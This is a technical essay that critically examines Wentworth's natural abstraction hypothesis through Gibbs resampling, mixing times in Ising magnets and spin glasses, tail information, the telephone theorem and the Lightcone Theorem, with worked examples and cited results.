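Now suppose the shared quantity is a bit, such as the result of a fair coin toss, and the system contains the bit and k copies of it. Each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A sweep redraws the bit given the copies, then all the copies given the bit.

With one copy, the bit and the copy have a correlation of 0.8, so a sweep keeps 0.64 of the original correlation. With three copies, the new bit nearly always follows the majority. The copies are unanimous 73% of the time, and then they identify the bit with 99.9% certainty. In the other 27% they split two to one and identify it with 90% certainty. A sweep multiplies the bit's correlation with its starting value by the average of (2 × certainty − 1)², which is

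0.73 × 0.9973² + 0.27 × 0.8² ≈ 0.90.

The same sum for five copies gives 0.97. The difference from the stick is clearer with more copies. The table gives relaxation times in sweeps, with τ = σ for the stick.

| Copies | Length: kept per sweep | Length: relaxation time | Bit: kept per sweep | Bit: relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 0.90 | 9.4 |
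| 5 | 0.83 | 5.5 | 0.97 | 32 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 11.5 | 0.999 | 930 |
| 21 | 0.95 | 21.5 | 0.999995 | 200,000 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 101.5 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10²³ |

The lifetime of the length grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the lifetime of the bit grows exponentially, roughly tripling with every two extra copies.

Small errors accumulate in a length but not in the bit. If two of the 21 copies are wrong, the other 19 still identify the bit almost perfectly, and the next sweep replaces all the copies with new ones, of which 10% are wrong on average. The bit flips only if about half the copies happen to be wrong in the same sweep. With a length, each sweep shifts the average slightly, the new measurements cluster around the shifted value, and nothing corrects the shift.

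Gerencsér and Ottolini (2020), in *Rates of convergence for Gibbs sampling*, prove that this kind of drift governs a broader class of systems. Their variables are numbers between 0 and 1, tied together by a network that keeps them within about 1/A of each other. For a fixed network and a large A, the number of updates before their common value is lost is proportional to A², as is the number of steps a random walk with step size 1/A takes to cover a distance of 1. They also note that an older general method of proof gives an upper bound exponential in A. That bound is correct but far too high, so an exponential upper bound on a sampler's running time is poor evidence that anything in it lasts exponentially long.

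Wentworth writes that the time a sampler needs to converge often grows exponentially with the number of variables, and he treats this as the reason that large models conserve information. But convergence time doesn't grow exponentially in his stick example or in the Gaussian model of the gear. For information to last exponentially long, a system needs separate groups of likely states with improbable states between them. Goldfeld, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Information Storage in the Stochastic Ising Model*, report that a cold magnet of n atoms, each interacting with every other, can keep one bit for an exponentially long time, while all its other information is lost after about n log n updates.

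Restricting the possible values is enough to move a quantity from one class to the other. Suppose everyone knows that the stick is a whole number of centimetres long. The average of 100 measurements, each accurate to a millimetre, has a standard error of 0.1 mm. The length would change by a centimetre only if this average were wrong by about 5 mm, or 50 standard errors, which has a chance of less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ per sweep. The length therefore no longer drifts, even though the measurements are as noisy as before.

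Lifetimes therefore depend on the sampler's prior as well as on the data. In the example of 1,001 genomes, the prior gave every frequency of a mutation equal probability. The frequency is continuous, and the number of carriers has a relaxation time of 501 sweeps. Even a letter shared by all the genomes begins to drift, because each departure from it makes the next one more likely. If the prior instead assumed that the species has one correct letter at each position, and that every genome departs from it with a fixed probability of 0.1%, the common letter would last exponentially long, even from the same 1,001 starting sequences.

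### When to stop

These lifetimes suggest when to stop resampling. In the Gaussian model, clearing the private details of all n variables takes a little more than ln n sweeps, while the average lasts for about n sweeps. With 10,000 variables, these limits are roughly 9 and 10,000 sweeps. After 100 sweeps, every variable has almost certainly been redrawn, and the average still has a correlation of 0.99 with its starting value.

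This also answers, for this model, a question that Wentworth deliberately left to mathematicians: how to take the number of variables and the number of updates to infinity. He saw that the order matters. Nothing survives if the number of updates goes to infinity first, and the average never moves if the number of variables does. He gave no rule for letting the two grow together. In this model, the number of sweeps can grow at any rate faster than log n and slower than n, such as √n. As n increases, the correlations of the private details then go to zero and the correlation of the average goes to one.

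Even inside the window, resampling doesn't keep the average exactly. Ten thousand variables determine θ to within about 0.01, or 6.6 bits. After 100 sweeps the average has drifted by about 0.14, and the final state contains only about 2.8 bits about where it started. A continuous quantity loses its fine digits long before its coarse ones, so only a rounded version lasts, and the rounding gets coarser over time. A well-copied bit stays intact throughout a far longer window.

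A window exists only if no lifetimes fall inside it. In a system made up of separate groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 variables, each group with its own shared θ, the group averages have relaxation times of 10, 100 and 1,000 sweeps. Stopping after 30 sweeps mostly preserves the averages of the two larger groups, while stopping after 300 preserves only the largest group's. With groups of every size in between, the lifetimes would form a continuous range, and the stopping time would determine which averages count as abstractions.

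## What does the argument assume about mixing?

Wentworth's argument assumes that shared information fades very slowly and that everything else fades quickly. A system can meet one of these conditions without the other. If the system is a set of independent coins, every original value disappears within a few sweeps, leaving no information to call an abstraction. A shuffled deck of cards, with each variable being the card at one position, keeps all 226 bits of the shuffle because the other 51 cards determine each card, so redrawing it changes nothing.

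Wentworth hoped that information lost very slowly in a finite system would never be lost in one with infinitely many variables. Mathematical physicists have studied infinite systems of this kind since the 1960s, and their theorems describe fairly precisely what information survives.

### Many variables or many updates?

In a noisy system, no information survives if the number of updates goes to infinity before the number of variables, n, does. If n goes to infinity while the number of updates stays fixed, the random updates almost never redraw any particular variable, so everything survives, including the private details that resampling was supposed to remove.

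The useful limit measures time in sweeps. Each variable is redrawn at its own random times, on average once per sweep. The number of variables, n, goes to infinity first, and the number of sweeps second. Every variable is then redrawn repeatedly, but a quantity whose lifetime in sweeps grows with n persists in this limit.

A commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* asked why we should expect a small summary if the system is infinite from the start, since the mutual information between its first and last states will often be infinite too.

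The commenter is right about the number of bits. A thousand tosses of a coin with unknown bias give 4.4 bits of information about the bias, a million give 9.4 and a trillion give 19.3. Infinitely many tosses determine every digit of the bias, and all of those infinitely many digits survive. But the summary is still a single number, so it is more useful to count how many numbers the summary needs than how many bits it contains.

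Infinitely many quantities can survive resampling. For example, if a system consists of infinitely many separate groups of coins, and each group has infinitely many coins and its own bias, then every group's bias survives. Wentworth's argument doesn't rule this out, because his theorems start from a function F that retains whatever survives and don't show that F is small.

### Tail information

In an infinite system, each complete state usually has probability zero, so listing the states' probabilities doesn't specify the distribution. Friedli and Velenik (2017), in *Infinite-Volume Gibbs Measures*, explain the standard alternative, which is to specify the distribution of every finite block of variables given everything outside it. A Gibbs measure is any joint distribution that agrees with all of these conditional distributions. Equivalently, redrawing any finite block given the rest leaves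 the joint distribution unchanged.

The same conditional distributions can be consistent with more than one Gibbs measure. Two infinite systems can therefore follow identical rules for redrawing every finite part and still have different joint distributions, and resampling cannot turn one into the other.

Tail information distinguishes them. A tail event is one whose occurrence is unaffected by changing any finite number of variables. In an infinite sequence of coin tosses, "more than 60% of all the tosses are heads" is a tail event if the percentage means the long-run share, but "the first toss is heads" isn't, because changing that one toss changes whether it occurs.

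Suppose each variable has finitely many possible values, and each value always has positive probability given the rest of the system. Suppose also that interactions weaken fast enough with distance for the resampling process to make sense. Then the information that survives endless resampling is exactly the tail information.

1. If no redraw of a single variable can change a quantity, then no finite set of changes can either, by the same path argument as in finite systems. The quantity is therefore a tail quantity.
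2. The converse needs more care. One update can't affect a tail event, but in an infinite system infinitely many alarms ring during every sweep. Friedli and Velenik prove that restricting a Gibbs measure to a tail event gives another Gibbs measure for the same conditionals. Resampling leaves this restricted distribution unchanged, so a system that starts inside the event stays inside it.
3. Everything else has to disappear. Richard Holley and Daniel Stroock proved this for a model of a magnet, and Albeverio, Kondratiev and Röckner (1997), in *Ergodicity of L(2)-semigroups and extremality of Gibbs states*, extended their result to variables that can take any real value. Albeverio, Daletskii and colleagues (2000), in *Stochastic dynamics of compact spins*, did the same for variables such as directions in space.

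The results in the third step concern extremal Gibbs measures, meaning those that aren't mixtures of other Gibbs measures for the same conditionals. Friedli and Velenik show that extremality is equivalent to every tail event having probability 0 or 1, and also to any local event becoming independent of everything sufficiently far away. Every Gibbs measure is a mixture of extremal ones in exactly one way, so we can draw a state from it by first picking an extremal measure at random and then drawing from that. The information that survives resampling is the choice of extremal measure, which plays the same role as the connected component in a finite system.

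Lanford and Ruelle (1969), in *Observables at Infinity and States with Short Range Correlations in Statistical Mechanics*, had a motive similar to Wentworth's. A crystal can have any orientation, and they wanted a principled way to split the distribution over all crystals into one distribution for each orientation. Fixing the position of every particle would split it further, but they considered that too fine to be interesting. They wanted a "natural" decomposition, in which two states count as different only if they differ far away, not just in local fluctuations.

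They weren't writing about concepts or minds, though, and Wentworth doesn't mention tail events. The link between his surviving information and theirs is inferred from the theorems and does not appear in either work.

Another drawback of the infinite version is that only facts spread over infinitely many variables count as tail information, so a gear of 10²³ atoms in an infinite universe has none of its own. Given enough sweeps, resampling erases the gear's rotation speed unless it is also recorded in infinitely many variables outside the gear. For the speed to survive without such records, we have to imagine the gear itself growing without limit while its speed remains a single number. This is a reasonable idealisation of a large gear, but choosing which object to enlarge already requires some idea of what the objects are.

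### Coins with an unknown bias

The simplest case is an infinite sequence of coin tosses whose probabilities don't depend on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that every such sequence can be produced by drawing a bias at random and then tossing a coin with that bias forever.

The long-run share of heads equals the bias, and it is tail information. When we discard one toss, the others still determine the bias exactly, so the new toss comes up heads with that probability, whatever the old result was. Each original result is therefore lost the first time that toss is redrawn, while the bias never changes. The tosses are independent given the bias, and both of Wentworth's assumptions hold exactly in this example.

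In a finite system, resampling makes the share of heads drift slowly, but it corrects errors in a well-copied bit. In the infinite limit both the share and the bit last for ever, so the theory of tail information doesn't distinguish them. In a real, finite system, the difference may determine whether there is any good time to stop resampling.

### A magnet that remembers one bit

Coins with a shared bias have their abstraction built in from the start. In a magnet it arises from the interactions. The Ising model gives each of n atoms a spin σ, which is +1 (up) or −1 (down), and makes states more likely when spins agree. In the mean-field version every spin interacts equally with every other:

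P(σ) ∝ exp((β/n) Σ σₓσᵧ), summed over all pairs of spins.

The number β measures how strongly spins tend to agree, and rises as the magnet gets colder. Physicists call the resampling process for this model Glauber dynamics. Each update picks a spin at random and sets it to +1 with probability (1 + tanh(βs))/2, where s is the sum of the other spins divided by n.

Nearly everything slow in this model happens to the magnetisation S, the average of all the spins. Over one sweep, S moves on average by about

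tanh(βS) − S.

When β is below 1, resampling pulls S towards zero. When β is above 1, zero becomes unstable and S settles near ζ or −ζ, where ζ is the positive solution of ζ = tanh(βζ). At β = 1.5, ζ is about 0.86, so a magnet with 93% of its spins up, or 93% down, tends to stay that way.

Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, worked out the mixing times. Below β = 1, the process mixes in about n log n / (2(1 − β)) updates, which is roughly nine sweeps for 10,000 spins at β = 0.5. From the worst starting state, the process stays almost as far as possible from its long-run distribution until shortly before that time, then gets close to it within a few sweeps. At β = 1, the mixing time is of order n^(3/2) updates, or √n sweeps. Above β = 1, it grows exponentially with n.

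Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, found the exponential rate. Their formula simplifies to a factor of

exp(n × [−½ ln(1 − ζ²) − ½βζ²]),

which at β = 1.5 is about e^(0.115n). The table gives the resulting relaxation times in sweeps, as rough orders of magnitude for β = 1 and β = 1.5.

| Spins | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
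|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000 | 2 | 30 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100 | 10⁵⁰⁰ |

Slow mixing alone wouldn't support Wentworth's argument, since it might mean that the cold magnet retains all the information in its initial state. Levin and colleagues tested this by flipping every spin whenever an update would make the magnetisation negative, so that S never falls below zero. This removes the distinction between mostly up and mostly down but keeps the rest of the dynamics. The mixing time then falls to order n log n, as in a warm magnet.

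The cold magnet keeps one bit, the sign of its magnetisation. For 1,000 spins at β = 1.5, we would read the same bit after 100 sweeps or after a billion, and it predicts each spin correctly 93% of the time. I think this is a good example for the resampling argument because the sign is not itself a variable in the system, and nobody designed the sampler to find it.

The same happens when spins interact only with their neighbours. On an infinite two-dimensional grid below the critical temperature, there are exactly two extremal Gibbs measures, one mostly up and one mostly down. Friedli and Velenik show that conditioning on the sign of the magnetisation gives the corresponding measure. In an even mixture of the two, spins remain correlated at any distance. Once the sign is known, the correlation between two spins goes to zero as the distance between them grows.

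In three dimensions, a magnet at low temperature can also be mostly up above some horizontal plane and mostly down below it, with the boundary staying in place. The height of the boundary is then tail information too, for anyone whose joint distribution gives such states positive probability.

### Long-lived but improbable states

Water heated carefully above its boiling point can stay liquid for a while. Physicists call such a state metastable because it lasts a long time but isn't the stable state under those conditions. Lanford and Ruelle asked whether metastable states last forever in an infinite system or are an effect of finite size. For gases on a lattice, they proved that a uniform infinite state can't satisfy all the equilibrium conditionals and still be only metastable. The tail information in such a state therefore never includes the fact that the system is metastable, as superheated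 water is.

Suppose a magnet has 1,000 spins at β = 1.5, and a weak external field multiplies the probability of a state by e^0.01 for every up spin and e^−0.01 for every down spin. If the magnet starts mostly down, it will stay that way for more than 10⁴⁵ sweeps. But a magnet drawn from the joint distribution has only about a 3 in 100 million chance of starting mostly down, so on average less than a millionth of a bit of this information survives.

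Mutual information is an average over starting states, so a fact that is almost always the same contributes almost nothing to it, however long it lasts. This seems like a defect in the measure, because someone who finds a magnet pointing opposite to its usual direction has learned something important about every atom in it.

The defect matters less if the joint distribution describes an observer's beliefs rather than thermal equilibrium. Graphite is the stable form of carbon at room temperature and pressure, and diamonds last only because they turn into graphite very slowly. Diamonds therefore have almost no probability in the equilibrium distribution for a lump of carbon, but an observer who knows they are fairly common gives them enough probability that "this is a diamond" survives resampling as a substantial fraction of a bit. Wentworth's procedure works with either distribution, but it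 gives different abstractions.

### Valleys without a simple description

In the magnet, the information that survives resampling is which of two valleys the system is in. A valley is a group of likely states surrounded by improbable ones. Both of the magnet's valleys have short descriptions, "mostly up" and "mostly down", but not all valleys do.

Suppose we write down a random list of 1,000 signs, one per spin, and change the interactions so that two spins tend to agree if their signs match and disagree if they don't. Multiplying each spin by its sign gives the ordinary magnet again, with exactly the same probabilities. One bit therefore survives for 10⁵⁰ sweeps, as before, and it records whether the spins mostly match the list or mostly oppose it. But about half the spins are up in either case, and a state looks like noise to anyone without the list. Stating what the surviving bit means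 requires the whole list, which takes a thousand bits.

The situation is worse in a spin glass, where the interactions are random. About half the pairs of spins tend to agree and half tend to disagree, and no assignment of signs can satisfy them all. At low temperature the system has many valleys, and it can stay in the one it starts in for an extremely long time. The only full description of a valley may be the typical value of every spin in it. In some versions, where spins interact in groups of three or more, the number of valleys grows exponentially with n over a range of temperatures, so the label of a valley contains a number of bits proportional to the size of the system.

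Such a label passes Wentworth's test because it lasts, it helps to predict every variable, and the remaining details can fade quickly once it is known. The label isn't simple, but the test doesn't measure simplicity. Most systems people care about may well be more like magnets than like spin glasses, but that would be a fact about those systems that resampling doesn't establish.

### Frozen details

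The deck of cards fails differently. Its details never fade because strict constraints prevent resampling from changing them. Wentworth's box of elastic balls has the same problem. If each redraw must preserve the total energy exactly, the energies of the other balls determine the energy of the redrawn ball. That ball can change its position and direction but not its speed, so every ball keeps its original speed forever.

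In the physical box, balls exchange energy by colliding. Resampling can imitate this by redrawing two balls at once, given the rest. The pair can then divide their joint energy differently, and after many such updates the only information left about the starting state is the total energy of all the balls.

Softening the constraint slightly doesn't solve the problem for single updates. Suppose the total energy can vary within a range 1% as wide as the typical energy of one ball. Each redraw can then change a ball's energy by at most 1% of that typical value, so the energy follows a random walk and takes tens of thousands of sweeps to become nearly independent of its starting value. Information about individual speeds therefore lasts longer than information about many quantities we would call abstractions. It is eventually lost, because every combination of speeds within the allowed range of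 total energy is possible. A theorem that covers only information that survives forever would therefore miss how long it lasts.

### No gap at the critical point

The critical point at β = 1 separates the warm magnet, which retains no information, from the cold one, which retains one bit. Ding and colleagues show that the change happens within a window around this point whose width is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of spins. With 10,000 spins, the relaxation time is 20 sweeps at β = 0.95, around 100 at β = 1 and around a billion at β = 1.05. Near this point, a small error in the sampler's model of the interactions could therefore add or remove an abstraction.

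At the critical point, the pull towards zero almost vanishes and the magnetisation drifts randomly. For 10,000 spins it is typically about 0.1 in size and moves by about 0.014 per sweep, so its starting value is lost after on the order of 100 sweeps. The details of individual spins fade sooner, so resampling can still be stopped after they are gone but while the magnetisation persists. But the larger the system, the less the magnetisation tells us about each spin. A magnetisation of 0.1 predicts an individual spin with 55% accuracy. With a trillion spins, the typical magnetisation is 0.001, the accuracy is 50.05%, and the relaxation time is about a million sweeps. In the infinite limit, the magnetisation is exactly zero and contains no information.

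On a grid, where spins interact only with their neighbours, the window also closes at the critical point. Patches of mostly up and mostly down spins exist at every size, and larger patches last longer. In simulations of the two-dimensional grid, a patch L spins wide lasts about L^2.17 sweeps, up to a constant factor. That gives about 150 sweeps for a width of 10, 22,000 for a width of 100 and 3 million for a width of 1,000. Patches of intermediate widths last for intermediate times, so there is no gap between short and long lifetimes.

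Stopping after 22,000 sweeps would thus keep the patches much wider than 100 spins and lose the much narrower ones. The resulting blurred picture of the system still has some use, and a longer run blurs it further. But the person who sets the stopping time chooses the resolution. The claim that different minds would arrive at the same abstractions holds only if the system itself determines the resolution, which it doesn't do at a critical point.

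### Update order and block size

Wentworth picks variables at random with equal probability, but for the cold magnet this choice can't matter much. Every update leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so at any given moment the up and down spins are as likely to balance exactly as in a fresh draw. With 1,000 spins at β = 1.5, that chance is less than 10⁻⁵¹. An update changes at most one spin, so the magnetisation can't change sign without passing through exact balance. The chance of a sign change within 10⁴⁸ updates is therefore less than one in a thousand, for any update order fixed in advance.

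For systems in which no quantity lasts long, Blanca and Rafid's theorem likewise covers every fixed order.

If the sampler redraws one coin a thousand times less often than the others, that coin keeps its original value for about a thousand sweeps, so it will look like an abstraction even though nothing else in the system contains information about it. Redrawing every variable equally often avoids this, but whether the frequencies are equal depends on how the system is divided into variables.

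Block resampling separates some of the failures from the successes. If we redraw two cards of the deck at once, they can swap places, and enough swaps erase the whole shuffle. The magnet's bit is much harder to erase. If we redraw 990 of 1,000 spins together at β = 1.5, and nine of the remaining ten point up, the chance that the new spins come out mostly down is about one in a billion. Each spin matches the majority direction 93% of the time, so ten spins together identify that direction almost perfectly.

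In an infinite system where every finite combination of values is possible, block size doesn't affect what survives forever, as long as the blocks are finite. Resampling one variable at a time already erases everything except tail information, which resampling a finite block cannot change.

However, redrawing larger blocks doesn't make the obscure bit in the hidden-signs system any easier to erase. Multiplying each spin by its sign from the hidden list turns that system into the ordinary magnet, whichever spins we redraw together, so the bit is exactly as hard to erase as "mostly up" is in the magnet.

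## Are distant parts independent once the surviving information is known?

In the cold magnet, distant spins become independent once we know whether the magnet is mostly up or mostly down. Wentworth claimed that in every system made of local interactions, distant parts are independent given the information that survives resampling. If so, once we know a gear's rotation speed, the rattling of the atoms on one side gives no further information about the rattling on the other. Someone could then study one part of a system closely while knowing only the abstraction and the part's immediate surroundings.

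### The telephone theorem

The claim builds on Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after the party game in which a whispered message passes down a line of people. Take a small chunk of metal B₀ and surround it with nested shells B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, which have no variables in common. If atoms interact only with their neighbours, each shell is a Markov blanket: once we know its state, the metal inside and the metal outside are independent. Anything that B₀ and B₅ have in common must therefore pass through the four shells between them, and

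I(B₀; B₁) ≥ I(B₀; B₂) ≥ I(B₀; B₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The mutual information must therefore settle at a limit, and beyond some shell almost no further information is lost.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, give a formal version. Let f_t = P(B₀ | B_t), which is the forecast of B₀ that someone would make after seeing only shell t. Then:

- P(B₀ | B_t) = P(B₀ | f_t), so the forecast retains everything in shell t that bears on B₀.
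- As t grows, f_t(B_t) converges in probability to a limit f_∞. The chance that the two differ by more than any fixed amount goes to zero.

The first statement is close to a tautology. To prove the second, go far enough out that the mutual information is within ε of its limit. For any later shell t + k,

I(B₀; B_t | B_{t+k}) = I(B₀; B_t) − I(B₀; B_{t+k}) < ε.

The equality holds because shell t + k gives no further information about B₀ once we know shell t. Someone who has seen the outer shell would therefore learn almost nothing more about B₀ from the inner one, so the forecasts from the two shells must nearly agree.

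Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* treats the case where no information about B₀ is lost between two successive shells. For finite variables, this happens if and only if some function of the first shell always equals some function of the second and each function retains all of its shell's information about B₀. Such a function is a common label in the sense of Gács and Körner.

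Information can also persist forever without any exact agreement. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third and throws the third away, then cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on, discarding the old pieces each time. Suppose each cut is off by about a millimetre and the original length was uncertain by about a centimetre. The first two pieces contain 3.8 bits about the original length, and no later generation contains fewer than 3.3 bits. This information is carried by the average length, which shifts by about 0.7 mm in the first generation and 0.001 mm in the twentieth, but never completely stops shifting. If each generation had only one piece, the errors would add up, leaving 0.5 bits after 100 generations and 0.007 bits after 10,000.

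### How small is the summary?

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires the information that matters far away to fit into a small summary. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth wrote that this part of the hypothesis was "basically proven", provided his proofs held up and their loopholes weren't critical. He acknowledged in the same passage that he hadn't yet addressed the summary's dimension, meaning how many numbers it contains.

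Chan and colleagues objected that the claim's only content is that the dimension is small. They agree that the world has good small summaries, but they base this on intuition and examples rather than on the theorems. Wentworth replied that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from experience with physics that distant layers would agree on only a few quantities, and he accepted that this is arguably false in general.

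The telephone theorem does not limit the size of f_t, which is an entire probability distribution over the states of B₀. If B₀ consists of 100 binary variables, f_t contains 2^100 probabilities. The theorem also holds when every layer copies the previous one perfectly and nothing is lost. For example, when a film is streamed through a dozen routers, billions of bits arrive intact, and no small set of numbers summarises them.

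Wentworth's box of elastic balls has a small summary, but that is a fact about gases. A proof of the hypothesis would need to rely on some general property that gases have and computer networks lack.

### One summary for every direction

The telephone theorem gives a separate summary for each sequence of blankets. Suppose a central office sends one message west along an endless line of telegraph stations and a different message east along another, and every station keeps a perfect copy. A sequence of blankets that moves outward along one line carries that line's message, while resampling preserves both messages.

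Wentworth wanted a single summary that would work for every sequence of blankets, and he proposed using the surviving information. He made two claims, which I'll call locality and containment.

Locality is Wentworth's claim that if the original distribution factors over a graph, so does the distribution of the final state X^∞ given the starting state X^0. The graph's lines join variables that interact directly, and a distribution factors over the graph if it is a product of terms that each involve only variables that are all joined to one another. Containment is the claim that the surviving information F(X^0) determines every telephone summary f_∞, for any sequence of nested blankets that don't overlap. He concluded that, given F, the mutual information between a chunk and the distant blankets goes to zero.

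His proof of locality combines three facts. After endless resampling, another redraw no longer changes the distribution of X^∞ given X^0. A redraw of variable i uses only the current values of its neighbours. And the starting state can influence a redraw only through the current state. Together these give

P(Xᵢ^∞ | all other variables in X^∞, and X^0) = P(Xᵢ | neighbours of i).

Every variable therefore depends on the rest of the system only through its neighbours, even when we know the starting state. Wentworth then applied the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which writes a distribution with this kind of local dependence as a product of local terms.

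### Where the locality proof fails

The Hammersley–Clifford theorem assumes positivity, which Yu's *Markov Random Fields* explains as the condition that values that can occur individually can also occur together. In a finite system, however, positivity means that no information survives resampling, so the theorem applies only where the locality claim is trivial.

A result by Julian Besag, which Yu also presents, gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Under positivity, the distribution of each variable given all the others determines the whole joint distribution. By Wentworth's equation, those conditional distributions are the same for every starting state, so the distribution of the final state must be the same too.

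*Generalisation of the Hammersley-Clifford Theorem on Bipartite Graphs* (2014) replaces positivity with a weaker assumption, that there is a "safe symbol", a value that any variable can take whatever the values of the others. In a finite system with a safe symbol, resampling can change the variables to that value one by one. Every state is therefore connected to the state in which all the variables have the safe value, so again no information survives.

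Without positivity, the step from local dependence to local terms can fail. On a statistics forum, Alex R. describes a well-known counterexample by John Moussouris. Four binary variables sit at the corners of a square. Eight of their sixteen combinations are equally likely, and the other eight never occur. Opposite corners are independent once we know the other two, but no product of terms for the four sides gives this distribution. Gandolfi and Lenarda dispute this reading of the example because it requires interactions along the sides to explain why some combinations are forbidden, which they consider unnatural. Either way, the example doesn't refute Wentworth's claim, because resampling can pass through all eight states in a ring, so there is no surviving information to condition on.

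An example with clocks refutes the claim for finite systems. A hall has one room on each side. Each room contains two 24-hour clocks, the hall contains a 12-hour clock, and all five show whole hours. The two clocks in a room differ by at most an hour, and each differs from the hall clock by at most an hour if we ignore morning versus afternoon. Every combination that obeys these rules is equally likely. Given the hall clock, the two rooms are independent. If the hall clock shows 3, for example, the clocks in each room are near 3:00 or near 15:00 with equal probability, regardless of the other room.

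Each update moves a clock by at most two hours, but over many updates all the clocks can drift around the whole day. The hall clock keeps the room clocks either roughly in step or roughly twelve hours apart, and no single update can turn one arrangement into the other. So one bit of information survives, namely whether the room clocks are in step.

Suppose we know this bit as well as the hall clock. If the rooms are in step and the left room is near 15:00, the right room must be near 15:00 too. Knowing the surviving information therefore makes the rooms dependent, although they are independent given the hall clock alone. Wentworth's equation still holds, because the hall clock and the other clock in the same room determine each room clock's distribution. But the hall clock no longer separates the two rooms, so locality fails. If we redrew both clocks in a room together, the bit would not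 survive.

Chan and colleagues report that Wentworth himself came to regard the proof of locality as incorrect.

### What can be saved

Infinite systems avoid part of the problem, because information can survive in them even when every finite combination of values is possible. In systems where the surviving information is exactly the tail information, knowing it doesn't change the conditional distribution of any finite block given everything outside the block. So if that distribution depends only on the block's neighbours, it still does once the surviving information is known. Locality for finite regions of these systems follows from theorems much older than Wentworth's argument.

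Wentworth's proof of containment starts from locality. If the same blankets still separate the system once we know X^0, the telephone theorem also applies to the final state. Any information that still travels far must then be carried by a quantity that has the same value when computed from each successive blanket. Since the blankets don't overlap, a redraw in one doesn't change the value computed from the next, so the quantity survives resampling. F therefore determines it, and it adds no information once we know F. The gap in the locality proof carries over to this argument. The argument also assumes that the values match exactly across blankets, but the string example shows that the match may only ever be approximate.

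Chan and colleagues sketch a proof of containment that doesn't use locality. A redrawn variable belongs to at most one blanket, so redrawing it leaves all the later blankets unchanged, and the limit of their forecasts, f_∞, stays the same. They warn that they haven't formalised the sketch. One difficulty is that a single sweep of an infinite system can alter every blanket.

Tail information resolves this difficulty. Changing any finite number of variables leaves f_∞ the same, so f_∞ is a tail quantity. All tail information survives in the infinite systems just described, so containment holds for them. Independence at a distance also holds, because correlations with a finite region vanish far away once we know the tail information.

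F contains every telephone summary, but it can also contain information that doesn't travel far. If each bit is stored in two neighbouring parts of the system, every bit survives resampling, but none of this information travels further than one step. F then contains every telephone summary only because it contains everything, and a useful abstraction would have to be much smaller.

### The maximum-entropy conjecture

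Wentworth also hoped to show that the details left over once we know the abstraction follow a simple kind of distribution. The idea comes from the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem of the 1930s. Suppose that a summary of fixed size captures everything that any number of independent measurements reveal about an unknown θ. Under some technical conditions, the measurements must then follow a distribution of the form

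P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(u(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here g(x) is a short list of features, u(θ) gives each feature a weight, h(x) is a fixed factor and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Coin tosses and bell curves both have this form. When h is constant, such a distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same feature averages.

Wentworth extended the theorem to large networks in which each variable interacts with only a few others. If a summary much smaller than the network captures everything about θ, all but a few of the network's local terms must have the exponential form. Chan and colleagues wrote out a proof, but some technical conditions still need to be clarified.

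The conjecture applies the extended theorem to resampling. The starting state replaces θ, the final state replaces the measurements, and F is the summary. If the conjecture were true, anyone who knew the abstraction could describe the remaining details with a few features and their weights, instead of a full table of probabilities, which would have 10^100 entries for 100 patches of wood with ten possible states each.

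The argument works only if F is small and locality holds, and Wentworth had proved neither. In 2022 he thought he had a proof of the conjecture. By the 2023 review he had told Chan and colleagues that the proof was wrong, and he thought the conjecture itself was 80% likely to be false.

The cold magnet on an infinite grid suggests one reason to doubt the conjecture. The rule for redrawing a spin given its neighbours is the same whether the magnet is mostly up or mostly down. If the surviving bit changed the weights of local features in a way that mattered, it would change this rule too. So the difference between the two phases can't lie in those weights, where the conjecture would put it.

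### The Lightcone Theorem

In May 2023, Wentworth published a result that avoids infinite limits. It concerns a sampler that can redraw many variables in each step, as long as no two are neighbours. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, one step can redraw all the black squares and the next all the white ones, so a sweep takes two steps.

Suppose X^0 is drawn from the joint distribution and the sampler runs for T steps. By the Lightcone Theorem, any parts of X^T that are at least 2T apart in the graph are exactly independent given X^0. The theorem doesn't require positivity or an infinite system. After ten sweeps of the chessboard, for example, T is 20, so regions at least 40 squares apart are independent given the starting state, even in a cold magnet, where such regions are normally strongly correlated.

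A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a short proof. Each redraw depends on the neighbours' current values and a fresh random number, so influence spreads by at most one edge per step. After T steps, a variable's value depends only on X^0 and on random numbers used fewer than T edges away. Two variables 2T edges apart share none of these random numbers, so they are independent given X^0.

Wentworth's proof uses a second process that never redraws the variables exactly T edges from some region. Given X^0, we know the values in this frozen ring at every step, so the inside and the outside evolve independently. The effects of freezing the ring spread by only one edge per step, so after T steps they have not reached the region or any variables at least 2T edges from it. Those two parts are therefore also independent given X^0 in the original process.

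X^T has the same distribution as the original system, so we can write

P(X = x) = Σ P(X^T = x | X^0 = x₀) P(X^0 = x₀), summed over all starting states x₀.

This has the same form as describing many die rolls in terms of the die's unknown bias, with X^0 in place of the bias. But X^0 is as large as the system it is supposed to explain, while the bias is only a few numbers. At T = 0 the theorem reduces to the fact that no correlations remain once the whole system is known.

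A commenter raised the related objection that the theorem seems to discard only information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth answered that resampling itself erases most of the information in X^0, and that this is the information he wants to discard. His answer is reasonable, but how much resampling erases in T steps depends on how fast the system mixes, which the Lightcone Theorem doesn't address.

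To compress X^0, Wentworth replaced it with the distribution P(X^T | X^0), stored as logarithms. This keeps only the information in X^0 that is relevant to the final state. But after finitely many steps, the distribution usually still depends slightly on many details of individual parts, so an exact summary may be almost as detailed as X^0.

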